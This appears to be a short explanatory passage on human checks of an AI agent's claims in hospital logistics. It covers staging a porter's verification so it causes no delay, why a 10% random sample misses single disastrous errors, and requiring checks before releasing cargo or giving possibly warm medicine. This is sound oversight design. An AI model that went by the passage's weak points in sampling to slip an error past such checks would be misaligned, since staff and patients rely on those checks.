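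Staging doesn't always cause a delay. Suppose an agent plans to redirect a truck to another hospital because a record shows space in the cold room there. If the two routes are the same for the next 40 minutes, the agent can keep the truck moving and ask a porter to check the cold room. If the porter answers before the routes split, the check causes no delay.

Random checks suit the many small claims that nobody would otherwise examine. They protect poorly against a single disastrous error, because a 10% sample will probably miss it. The hospital should require a check every time before steps such as releasing cargo to an unfamiliar carrier or giving a patient medicine that may have become too warm.

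Waiting can cause irreversible harm, as when a sensor reports that a cold room storing medicine has failed. The agent should then ask a porter to move the medicine to a working fridge immediately and check the cold room's thermometer. If the alarm was false, the porter can move the medicine back.
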